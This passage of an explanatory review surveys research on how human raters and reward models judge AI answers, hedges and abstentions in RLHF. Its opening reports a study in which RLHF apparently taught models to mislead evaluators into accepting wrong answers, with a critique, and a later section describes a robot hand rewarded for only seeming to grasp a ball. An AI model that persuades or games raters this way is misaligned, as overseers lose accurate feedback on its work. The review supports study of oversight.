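RLHF might train a model to convince raters rather than inform them, if convincing them is easier. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by comparing how well people judged the output of models before and after RLHF. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. The evaluators could read the passage and saw a model's argument for one of the answers. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

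The researchers trained two versions of the reading model with RLHF, each using a different reward model. After training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for one version and from 46.7% to 70.2% for the other. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators spent at least as much time as before, and the models had hardly become more accurate.

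A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, from ICLR Blogposts, found serious faults in how the researchers had trained the reading models. The reward models never received the passage, and the model under training received only the beginning, which in 86–88% of cases was not enough to answer the question. The critics reran one of the two reading experiments with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

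The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models this much more misleading. It bears less on how well people judge answers, because Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators the passage, and the evaluators still accepted more than four in ten of the wrong answers from models that had not yet had RLHF.

The faulty training also resembles asking a model about a fact it never learned, a case that matters for abstention. The model saw only the start of a passage, so it often couldn't work out the right answer. The task still required it to choose one, and the reward model couldn't check the choice, so the model could improve its score only by arguing more persuasively.

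### Raters also reject true statements

Raters can also make the opposite error and miss false claims. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 crowdworkers to compare short hotel advertisements written by a model with the longer descriptions they summarised, and to mark anything the description didn't support. Only 24% passed both attention checks, despite a bonus for passing and three trial runs to improve the instructions. One of the checks advertised views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai.

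When the company's own experts reviewed 60 of the crowdworkers' error marks, they found that 32 pointed to text with no error. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers marked a fact as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in a long description. Pairs of crowdworkers who read the same text also disagreed widely about where the errors were, and their marks overlapped by only about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

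Raters who reject whatever they can't quickly confirm would mostly push a model to abstain on obscure subjects, including on questions it could answer.

### Which remedies improve fact-checking

Some of the best evidence on remedies comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study. Crowdworkers used the web to check 1,918 sentences from replies by Gemini, the company's assistant. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three specially trained raters as the truth. They also built an AI rater that searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict.

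| Who judged the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One crowdworker | 75.1% |
| Majority of several crowdworkers | 80.6% |
| The AI rater | 87.7% |
| The AI rater, with crowdworkers deciding when it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with crowdworkers seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |
| One crowdworker, after the group had gained practice | 82.7% |

**Combining people and AI.** The AI rater was better overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for crowdworkers, so letting them decide those sentences improved the combined accuracy. A majority vote among crowdworkers also helped, but it can't correct an error that most of them miss.

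**Showing the AI's evidence without its verdict.** The researchers tried nine ways of helping crowdworkers with these difficult sentences. Only one, showing them search results and quotations without any conclusion, raised their accuracy significantly, from 67.3% to 73.3%. When crowdworkers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

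Individual crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, but taking more time may also have helped, since the crowdworkers slowed from about 25 sentences an hour to 13. By the last round, the AI's evidence no longer helped them significantly, and seeing its full output, with a verdict and a confidence level, made them less accurate.

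Offering raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of verdicts right made no significant difference to their accuracy on the difficult sentences, which went from 67.3% to 68.9%.

Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall scores reflected specific errors more closely when the raters looked for those errors first. This takes extra time, but it could lead raters to give more weight to false statements they have noticed.

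Expertise alone can be little help in telling true claims from false ones. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. Among these claims, the researchers hid 143 with known labels, 120 of which contained planted errors. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, whereas rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. They correctly labelled between 53% of the planted errors, if they got all 23 true claims right, and 73%, if they got all 23 wrong.

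The specialists then reviewed evidence from a series of AI fact-checkers wherever an AI disagreed with the current label. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first round, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. In the first round, specialists accepted the correction in 80% of cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and the AI misled them in only 17% of cases where they had been right and it was wrong.

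These specialists saw the AI's verdicts and still benefited, unlike the crowdworkers at Google DeepMind, possibly because they had already reached their own conclusion and could compare the AI's reasons with it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less blindly on AI advice if they had to make their own decision first. The specialists also knew the subject and had another chance to examine each disputed claim, so the AI may not account for all of the improvement.

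Checking 944 claims this carefully took Huang and colleagues more than 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes per claim. Most of that time went into the first round, and each later round took less time as fewer disagreements remained. The crowdworkers at Google DeepMind spent between two and five minutes on a sentence. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the errors models make on their own, so the specialists' 90.9% may not carry over to ordinary replies.

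### Better checking doesn't reveal what the model knows

These remedies help a rater learn about the subject of a question and check answers, but not find out what the model knows. A rater who has thoroughly researched the rodeo question still can't judge whether a model that replied "I don't know" had learned the answer.

Better checking might make raters harsher toward abstention. A rater who found the answer in thirty seconds may feel that any competent model should have known it, and mark down a model that was right to abstain.

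The researchers at Google DeepMind ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence and counted how often it reached the same verdict, then used that count to decide whether to hand the sentence to people. The raters in these experiments never saw a similar count for the model they were judging.

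## Experiments on raters: what people believe a model knows

A rater who can't see whether a model knows an answer can still guess from how hard the question looks, how the model writes or how it did on earlier questions. If these guesses were accurate, raters could reward abstention mostly when the model doesn't know the answer. Three sets of experiments suggest that the guesses are often poor. A fourth suggests that people's beliefs about an agent's ability affect which behaviour they prefer. None of the four asked people to judge an abstention.

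### Guessing from a model's explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence. They used 350 multiple-choice exam questions each for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o mini. For the exam questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For the trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

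The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with the model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They didn't see the model's confidence, and those who judged trivia were told not to look anything up. In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read explanations in the model's default style.

The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well people's confidence in its answers matches that accuracy. To measure it, the researchers grouped answers by confidence and averaged the distance between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those are right, that group has an error of 0.3. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well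 people's confidence does, measured by AUROC.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** (lower is better) | | | |
| The model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People's confidence, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People's confidence, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | | |
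| The model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People's confidence, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People's confidence, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, the calibration gap was about 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. The discrimination gap was large for all three, at 0.16, 0.14 and 0.19. People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did no better than the rest.

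On the exam questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much. The choice of questions may exaggerate this, because the researchers spread them evenly over the model's confidence levels, which meant including more hard ones than usual. For example, GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident in the model.

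The discrimination figures suggest how well raters could teach a model to abstain. Suppose a rater sorts questions into known and unknown with an AUROC of 0.59, and the model learns to abstain on exactly the questions the rater calls unknown. Its honesty score, as Yang and colleagues define it, would be 59%, because the score equals the AUROC when there are only two categories and ties count as half. Sorting with GPT-4o mini's AUROC of 0.78 would give 78%, and a model that never abstains gets 50%. Raters might not even reach 59%, since Steyvers and colleagues' participants saw an answer and an explanation, and a rater judging "I don't know" sees neither.

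### Longer explanations and matched wording

A second experiment, with 179 participants, varied the confidence and length of the explanations. They opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. The shortest explanations gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

Participants trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models write convincing explanations, but they tested neither. RLHF may have trained models to do so because people tend to prefer detailed explanations, or a model that has already given an answer may simply continue with text that supports it.

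Participants were less confident when the model opened its answer by saying it was not sure, but this wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of matching them, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. In these ratings, the discrimination gap was smaller by about two thirds for GPT-3.5, a third for PaLM 2 and half for GPT-4o mini. The calibration gap was smaller by 71% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, people's confidence became better calibrated than the model's.

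These estimates are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's AUROC drops from 0.694 to 0.649, still above the 0.589 with default explanations.

Matched wording didn't help participants choose the right option themselves, since few of them knew more than the model. But it gave them some information about whether the model was likely to be wrong, and a rater needs only that, not the right option, to decide whether the model should have abstained.

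However, the models did not match their wording to their confidence on their own. The researchers had to read the confidence from the model's internal probabilities and assign the wording accordingly. Raters in ordinary RLHF see whatever wording the model produces, and their ratings are partly meant to teach the model to express uncertainty in the right places.

### Guessing from earlier answers

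People can also learn about a model by watching it answer questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, from law and medicine to logic puzzles.

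For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those. According to its predictions, people revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. People also seem to learn little about how a model will do on a hard question when it gets an easy one right, but to expect it to fail the hard question when it gets the easy one wrong.

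This reasoning can fail badly with language models. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about saving and consumption but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also worked out where one footballer ended up after a series of position swaps, but failed on an almost identical puzzle. In each pair, people who saw the correct answer raised their estimate of the chance that the model would get the other question right.

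In a smaller comparison, Vafa and colleagues asked people to make the same kind of prediction about humans and models without telling them which was which. It covered 585 pairs of questions from school chemistry and logical deduction. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, or confident that it would be wrong, their predictions were correct more often for humans than for models. The human answers came from only 15 people, so this is weak evidence about other subjects.

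Good general performance can make the problem worse. Vafa and colleagues considered a user who relies on a model only when they believe its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α), where α is the weight they give to errors. This has the same form as the answering threshold, but here the user makes the decision. The researchers scored a belief *b* as *b* points if the model was right and α(1 − *b*) if it was wrong, then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1.

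GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569, at a threshold of 50%. At 99% it had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392. Users who saw GPT-4 succeed would apparently expect too much of it on questions where it failed. But the scores at 99% are very close together, and they are based on beliefs predicted by BERT rather than on survey answers.

### Why people misjudge models

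Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. They tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them, and the average person solved 67%. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem, but participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. Their expectations of ChatGPT fell with difficulty about half as steeply as their expectations of a human.

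This matters for raters who judge an abstention by how easy the question looks. Ashuach and colleagues found that models tend to get the same factual questions right, but this helps raters only if those questions also look easy to people. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, the questions the model got right weren't the ones that looked easy to people. Raters may do better with factual questions, because facts that few people know probably also appear less often in a model's training text. The experiment leaves this open because it covered only mathematics and a single model that is now several generations old.

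### How beliefs about ability enter a preference

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that misjudging a model affects how people rate it. Their example is a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but the long one is better if it sometimes swerves. If a rater overestimates the car and prefers the short road, training on that preference may lead the car to drive off the cliff.

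Standard theories of RLHF leave this belief out. One assumes that raters add up the rewards in each clip of behaviour they see. Another assumes that they judge each action by how well things would go if the agent then behaved perfectly. Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect agent with the one that the rater imagines. The probability that the rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

σ( α( *B*₁ − *B*₂ ) ), with *B* = Σₜ γᵗ *A*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

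Here *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t* of a clip and *a*ₜ is the agent's action. The advantage *A* measures how much better that action is than the imagined agent's usual behaviour in that situation, assuming the imagined agent takes over afterwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The number α, unrelated to the α in Vafa and colleagues' threshold, sets how consistently the rater prefers the clip with the higher *B*. σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss.

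In the paper's simplest case, which closely resembles abstention, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that leads to a second choice, where it either wins or loses the same amount. The risk is worth taking only if the agent will make the winning choice more than half the time. If abstaining is the safe action and answering is the risky one, this is the earlier point system with a 1-point penalty and a threshold of 0.5. Two raters who agree completely about the value of right and wrong answers could then disagree about an abstention, because one thinks the model knows the answer and the other doesn't.

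A rater who compares an abstention with a finished answer can see whether the answer was correct, if they are able to check it. Their belief about what the model knows matters more when they can't check the answer or have only the abstention to judge.

### A limit on the damage

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one that leads raters to give the preferences that produce the best possible agent after training. This isn't always a belief in perfect behaviour, because training may never make the agent perfect. They then prove a limit on how much a mistaken belief can cost:

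*J*(actual) ≥ *J*(ideal) − δ / (1 − γ).

*J* is an agent's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ. *J*(ideal) is for an agent trained on preferences that follow the ideal belief, and *J*(actual) is for one trained on the rater's actual preferences. δ is the largest difference, for any action, between the value the rater gives it and its value under the ideal belief. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up a loss that recurs at every step, because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most 20.

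That is the worst case, in which the agent faces the misjudged choice at every step. If it faces that choice only a small part of the time, the limit shrinks in proportion. Similarly, a rater who misjudges what a model knows about rodeos does little damage if users rarely ask about them.

The proof assumes that raters apply their beliefs without error, that each clip lasts one step, and that the agent stores a separate choice for every situation. Language models don't meet the last condition, because training on one question also changes the replies to others. Dandekar and colleagues point out that their argument doesn't directly cover such agents. The proof also requires the ideal belief to give each action its true value for the best trained agent. Ranking the actions correctly isn't enough, because a small change in the belief could reverse an important choice.

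### A simulated test of mistaken beliefs

The researchers also simulated a less idealised agent on a seven-by-seven grid. Reaching the goal earned 200 points, and each of the two cliff squares on the direct path to it subtracted 200. The agent had a fixed noise level, the probability that it moved at random instead of as intended. A simulated rater compared clips from 100 random runs, assuming a noise level that could differ from the true one. The table shows the average reward after training.

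| Noise that the rater assumed | Actual noise 0 | Actual noise 0.1 | Actual noise 0.3 | Actual noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. At an actual noise of 0.1, however, the agent did about twice as well when the rater wrongly assumed no noise, a difference far larger than the margin of error. At an actual noise of 0.5, assuming 0.1 gave a worse result than assuming 0, even though 0.1 is closer to the truth.

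Compared with the correct belief, treating the noisiest agent as perfect lost about 1.1 points, whereas treating the perfect agent as noisy lost between 4.4 and 6.2. These amounts depend on the layout of the grid and the rewards, so they don't show whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a language model. Given these losses, though, a developer can't assume that every correction to raters' beliefs will improve the result.

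### Changing people's beliefs about a car

The researchers tested real people's preferences with videos from a driving simulator. They randomly assigned 259 participants to three groups. One group first saw a car drive well and overtake safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no introductory video. Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair, one showed faster driving that would be riskier if the car made a mistake, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving.

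After removing people who failed attention checks and evening out the groups, the researchers analysed 46 participants per group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (*p* = 0.015, meaning a difference this large would be unlikely if the videos had no effect). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would prefer more cautious driving 31 percentage points more often than the other would. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (*p* = 0.229 for the crash video and 0.847 for the good driving).

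The crash might have made people more nervous about driving in general without changing what they thought of this car. To check, the researchers asked participants right after the video which skills the car should learn. GPT-4 scored their written replies, and those who had seen the crash were more critical of the car. This supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who have just watched a crash are likely to mention it whatever they expect the car to do next.

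The analysis also included only preferences that participants were extremely confident about. If the videos affected confidence as well as preferences, this filter could have changed the size of the difference. The researchers didn't train a car on the preferences.

### What carries over to abstention

Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Vafa and colleagues estimated whether answers would be right, as a user might, and didn't label training data. Dandekar and colleagues' participants did express preferences of the kind used in training, but about driving, where the danger of overestimating the agent is obvious. A rater may not see a similar danger in a trivia question. Professional raters also see far more replies than the participants in any of these studies, and may learn to recognize patterns in a model's replies.

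Raters probably have only a rough idea of which questions a model can answer, since people did badly even when shown explanations or earlier answers. It is less clear how strongly this affects their ratings of abstention. Their beliefs about the model matter when the instructions leave them to decide whether it should have answered, but not when they follow a rule such as "give every abstention the same score."

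### Telling raters what the model can do

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations before they begin, or repeatedly showing them samples of its latest behaviour during training. They stress that the samples must be representative. Showing only a model's mistakes could lead raters to reward abstention everywhere, while hiding the mistakes could lead them to reward guessing. Raters might not notice being steered. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

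To judge abstention, raters would need more detail than a model's overall success rate, which would give them no reason to favour abstention on some questions but not on others.

A separate record for each topic would be more useful, but people may not use it well. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it isn't. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people turned against a forecasting program after watching it work, even when they saw it outperform a human.

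Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether practice corrects such beliefs. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems to a human or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had solved it. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 55% of participants ended up with this policy, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Raters might learn more from a model's record if the interface doesn't present the model as a person.

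Raters would benefit most from information about the specific question. If a rater saw "I don't know" next to ten other replies from the same model, all of them "Idaho", they would recognise over-abstention at once. But a developer with those ten replies and an answer key doesn't need a rater to reach the same conclusion. Showing samples to raters makes more sense for questions that have no answer key, such as requests for a long explanation. Raters would have to rely partly on whether the samples agreed, even though a model can repeat the same error ten times.

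A short search found no experiment that showed raters a model's confidence or past results before they rated its abstentions. Some work comes close. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, 2025) tested whether showing raters normally hidden quantities changes their preferences, but in tasks made up of a sequence of decisions. *Know What Not To Know* (2023) studied how a labelling aid that can abstain affected the labels 108 people chose for sentences, but not whether the aid was right to abstain.

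Some researchers deliberately hide the model's identity from annotators. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of abstention, showed its three annotators the question and the reply but not which model had written it. This keeps a model's reputation from influencing the labels and does no harm when annotators only have to recognise an abstention, but it withholds information they need to judge whether the abstention was right.

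Developers could also correct for raters' beliefs afterwards instead of trying to change them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a robot hand that raters rewarded for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper argues that a developer who knew what the raters thought they had seen could count the reward towards grasping instead of towards the hand's actual position. For abstention, developers could ask raters how likely they think the model is to know the answer, and treat a low rating of an abstention differently if the raters were sure that it did. The proposal is theoretical, and it concerns beliefs about what an AI did. To tell which beliefs about the model's knowledge were mistaken, developers would also have to find out what the model knows.

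## Audits of preference data and reward models

The experiments described so far recruited people specifically to judge answers or models. Developers also have many comparisons from ordinary training, and the reward models they fitted to them. Researchers can audit the comparisons by counting how often raters chose hedged replies, and the reward models by checking how the score changes when a reply sounds less certain.

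### Hedges in stored comparisons

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) carried out an early audit of this kind in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They searched four public comparison datasets, which the open-source project OpenAssistant had used to train a reward model, for hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the raters weren't rewarding displays of certainty. They tended to prefer plain wording, and hedged texts won about 9% less often than plain ones. Some of these choices may not have come from people, since one dataset is described as synthetic in its title.

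The researchers then gave the OpenAssistant reward model 183 questions about capital cities, with replies in 30 common wordings. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

The two results differ greatly in size. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that, with a gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged answers, raters will choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The 9% difference in the stored comparisons corresponds to a gap of only about 0.1 to 0.2 points.

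### Why the reward model's penalty is so much larger

Part of the difference may come from the test. In a one-line reply about a capital city, the hedge is most of what distinguishes the versions. The stored texts are often much longer, and a hedge in them may concern a single detail. Raters might also have strongly preferred the plain one-line replies, but Zhou and colleagues didn't ask anyone to compare them.

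Hedged replies may also be less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues put exam questions to nine chat models, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the emphatic ones 53%. A rater who cared only about correctness would therefore reject hedged replies more often. So the figures of 5.02% and 4.47% don't establish that raters are biased against uncertainty, although Zhou and colleagues interpret them that way. The experiment by Hosking and colleagues is better evidence of such a bias, because raters marked more errors in cautious texts even though those texts contained fewer.

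Even unbiased raters could produce a biased reward model. If hedges usually accompany wrong answers in the training comparisons, the reward model can learn to treat a hedge as a sign of error. It will then lower the scores of correct answers that are hedged, too.

Reward models may also amplify weak patterns in their training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies to exaggerate one of five features, such as length or jargon, while changing as little else as possible. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose a reply with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models were more likely to favour it (+0.36). In a sample of the training data, when only one of two replies contained jargon, raters chose that reply 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on that data disagreed with the majority of raters on more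 than half of the test pairs for jargon. A slight preference in the data can therefore accompany a strong one in the reward model, but the study doesn't prove that the first caused the second.

### What users do with a hedge

A user study in the same paper by Zhou and colleagues shows that missing hedges matter because users take an unhedged answer as certain. Participants played a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin and decided whether to rely on its answer or look it up. At first they saw only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the wording was emphatic and about as often when it was plain, but looked up the answer about 90% of the time after a hedge.

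Three more groups of 25 participants played 50 rounds with feedback. Relying on a correct answer earned 1 point, relying on a wrong one lost 1, and looking the answer up earned 0. In one group, Marvin hedged all its wrong answers and none of its correct ones, and participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In another group, five of the first 20 answers were emphatic but wrong. Participants made the right decision in 76% of those early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, even though Marvin's wording was reliable by then. In the last group, five early answers were hedged but correct. These participants did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98% in the later rounds.

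Unnecessary hedges did only temporary harm in this small game, unlike false certainty, which did lasting harm. Yet the OpenAssistant reward model rewards a model for dropping its hedges.

### Identical replies with different stated confidence

An auditor can isolate the effect of stated confidence by changing nothing else in a reply. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of replies from a test set for reward models. They added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. Both reward models they highlight consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even for replies that people had rejected.

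Leng and colleagues note that the usual training comparisons rarely contain numerical confidence scores. Raters probably never taught these models to prefer a confidence score of 9 to one of 2, so the preference must have carried over from something else, perhaps from better replies tending to use confident wording.

They tried two repairs. The first trains the reward model further on copies of the same reply, so that it gives a higher score to high confidence on replies people chose and to low confidence on replies people rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

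*r* = *r̂* + 2( *r̂* − *m* )( *s* − 0.5 ).

Here *r̂* is the score of the reply without its confidence statement, *m* is a running average of such scores, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a reply scores 1 point above average, full confidence adds 1 point and zero confidence subtracts 1. If it scores 1 point below average, the effects reverse.

Both repairs judge a reply by its score from people or the reward model, without checking it against an answer key. A convincing wrong answer therefore still scores higher when the model states it confidently.

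Leng and colleagues then trained models with the repaired rewards and tested them on six sets of questions. When Llama 3 8B answered without reasoning first, both repairs reduced its calibration error on all six sets compared with ordinary RLHF. Discrimination hardly improved. On a set of common-sense questions, the second repair cut calibration error from 0.173 to 0.046 but raised AUROC only from 0.582 to 0.584. Over the six sets, AUROC rose on three with the first repair and four with the second, and it never exceeded about 0.61. The models seem to have learned more about stating lower confidence than about which answers were likely to be wrong.

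### Newer reward models still penalise hedges

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. One was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues audited, and the other four were newer and near the top of a public ranking. The researchers compared plain answers to multiple-choice questions with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

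They argue that a reward model able to answer the question should rank the possibilities in this order, from best to worst:

1. a correct answer without a hedge
2. a correct answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
4. a wrong answer without a hedge

All five models usually broke this order by scoring the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one, except for one model on one of the four question sets. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the top-ranked model scored the hedged wrong answer higher only 2.4% of the time.

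The bias also led to errors. When the researchers hedged the correct answer, the models picked it over an unhedged wrong answer less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points. The older OpenAssistant model lost only 9.4, but it picked the correct answer only about half the time without a hedge, so it had little accuracy to lose and wasn't necessarily fairer to hedges.

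### Removing one direction from the reward model

A reward model turns a prompt and reply into a long list of numbers, its internal activity, from which its last layer computes the score. Fein and colleagues averaged this activity over many hedged answers and again over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of possible activity, along which hedged and plain replies tend to lie apart. They then removed this direction from the activity **h** for every new reply:

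**h**′ = **h** − ( **p** · **h** ) **p**,

where **p** is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the hedging direction. If the activity consisted of just two numbers, say (3, 4), and hedging moved only the first, the repair would turn it into (0, 4). The last layer would then compute the score from what was left. The repair needs some example pairs but no retraining.

After the repair, the drop in accuracy for hedged correct answers almost disappeared, and average performance on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The table shows the MMLU results before and after the repair. The last two columns compare the correct answer with a hedged version.

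| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored above plain wrong answer | Plain correct answer scored above hedged one, on questions the reward model gets right | The same, on questions it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 37.6% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 58.3% | 48.6% → 39.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 2.9% → 82.9% | 99.5% → 62.7% | 95.4% → 41.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 6.1% → 69.7% | 99.8% → 69.6% | 98.7% → 49.7% |
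| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 28.3% → 80.4% | 95.8% → 75.1% | 82.3% → 40.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 2.4% → 47.1% | 99.7% → 65.4% | 98.6% → 33.7% |

After the repair, the models generally favoured plain answers on questions they got right and favoured hedged ones on questions they got wrong. But one repaired model still favoured the plain answer on 60.8% of the school mathematics problems it got wrong.

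The honesty score of Yang and colleagues, applied to hedges instead of abstentions, gives a rough measure of how well these preferences track knowledge. The calculation assumes that a model hedges whenever the reward model scores the hedged version higher, and it counts a question as known if the reward model gets it right. On MMLU, the score would be 51% to 58% before the repair and 60% to 67% after it, where 50% means that hedging is unrelated to knowledge. The repair therefore makes hedges more common and ties them more closely to knowledge, but many would still fall on questions counted as known.

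Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In a second test, Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to replies and measured how closely the label a reward model favoured correlated with correctness. For one Skywork model, removing the direction raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386. For another, which started at 0.350, removing the whole direction lowered the correlation to 0.129, while removing only half left it almost unchanged.

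### The reward model's knowledge and the trained model's knowledge

The repaired score depends on which questions the reward model can answer correctly, but whether to hedge should depend on which ones the trained model can answer correctly. The two sets will often match, since models tend to get the same factual questions right. When they don't, some mismatches have worse consequences than others.

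Suppose the reward model can identify Idaho as the location of the rodeo hall of fame and the model in training can't. The reward model can then score "Texas" below "Idaho", much as an answer key would, which discourages guessing. But if only the model in training can identify the location, the repaired reward model will tend to score "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Idaho" above "It's Idaho". Training then teaches the model to express doubt about something it reliably gets right. This would happen more often when a small reward model scores a more capable model, and the five reward models in this study had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

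Fein and colleagues measured how the repair changed scores but did not train an assistant with the repaired hedging scores. They did check the repair on general conversations, using cases where the original and repaired models preferred different replies. Another AI model judged that the repaired model's preferred replies expressed more uncertainty. This confirms that the repair works outside exam questions, but it doesn't show whether the added uncertainty was warranted.

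### Some reward models favour vagueness

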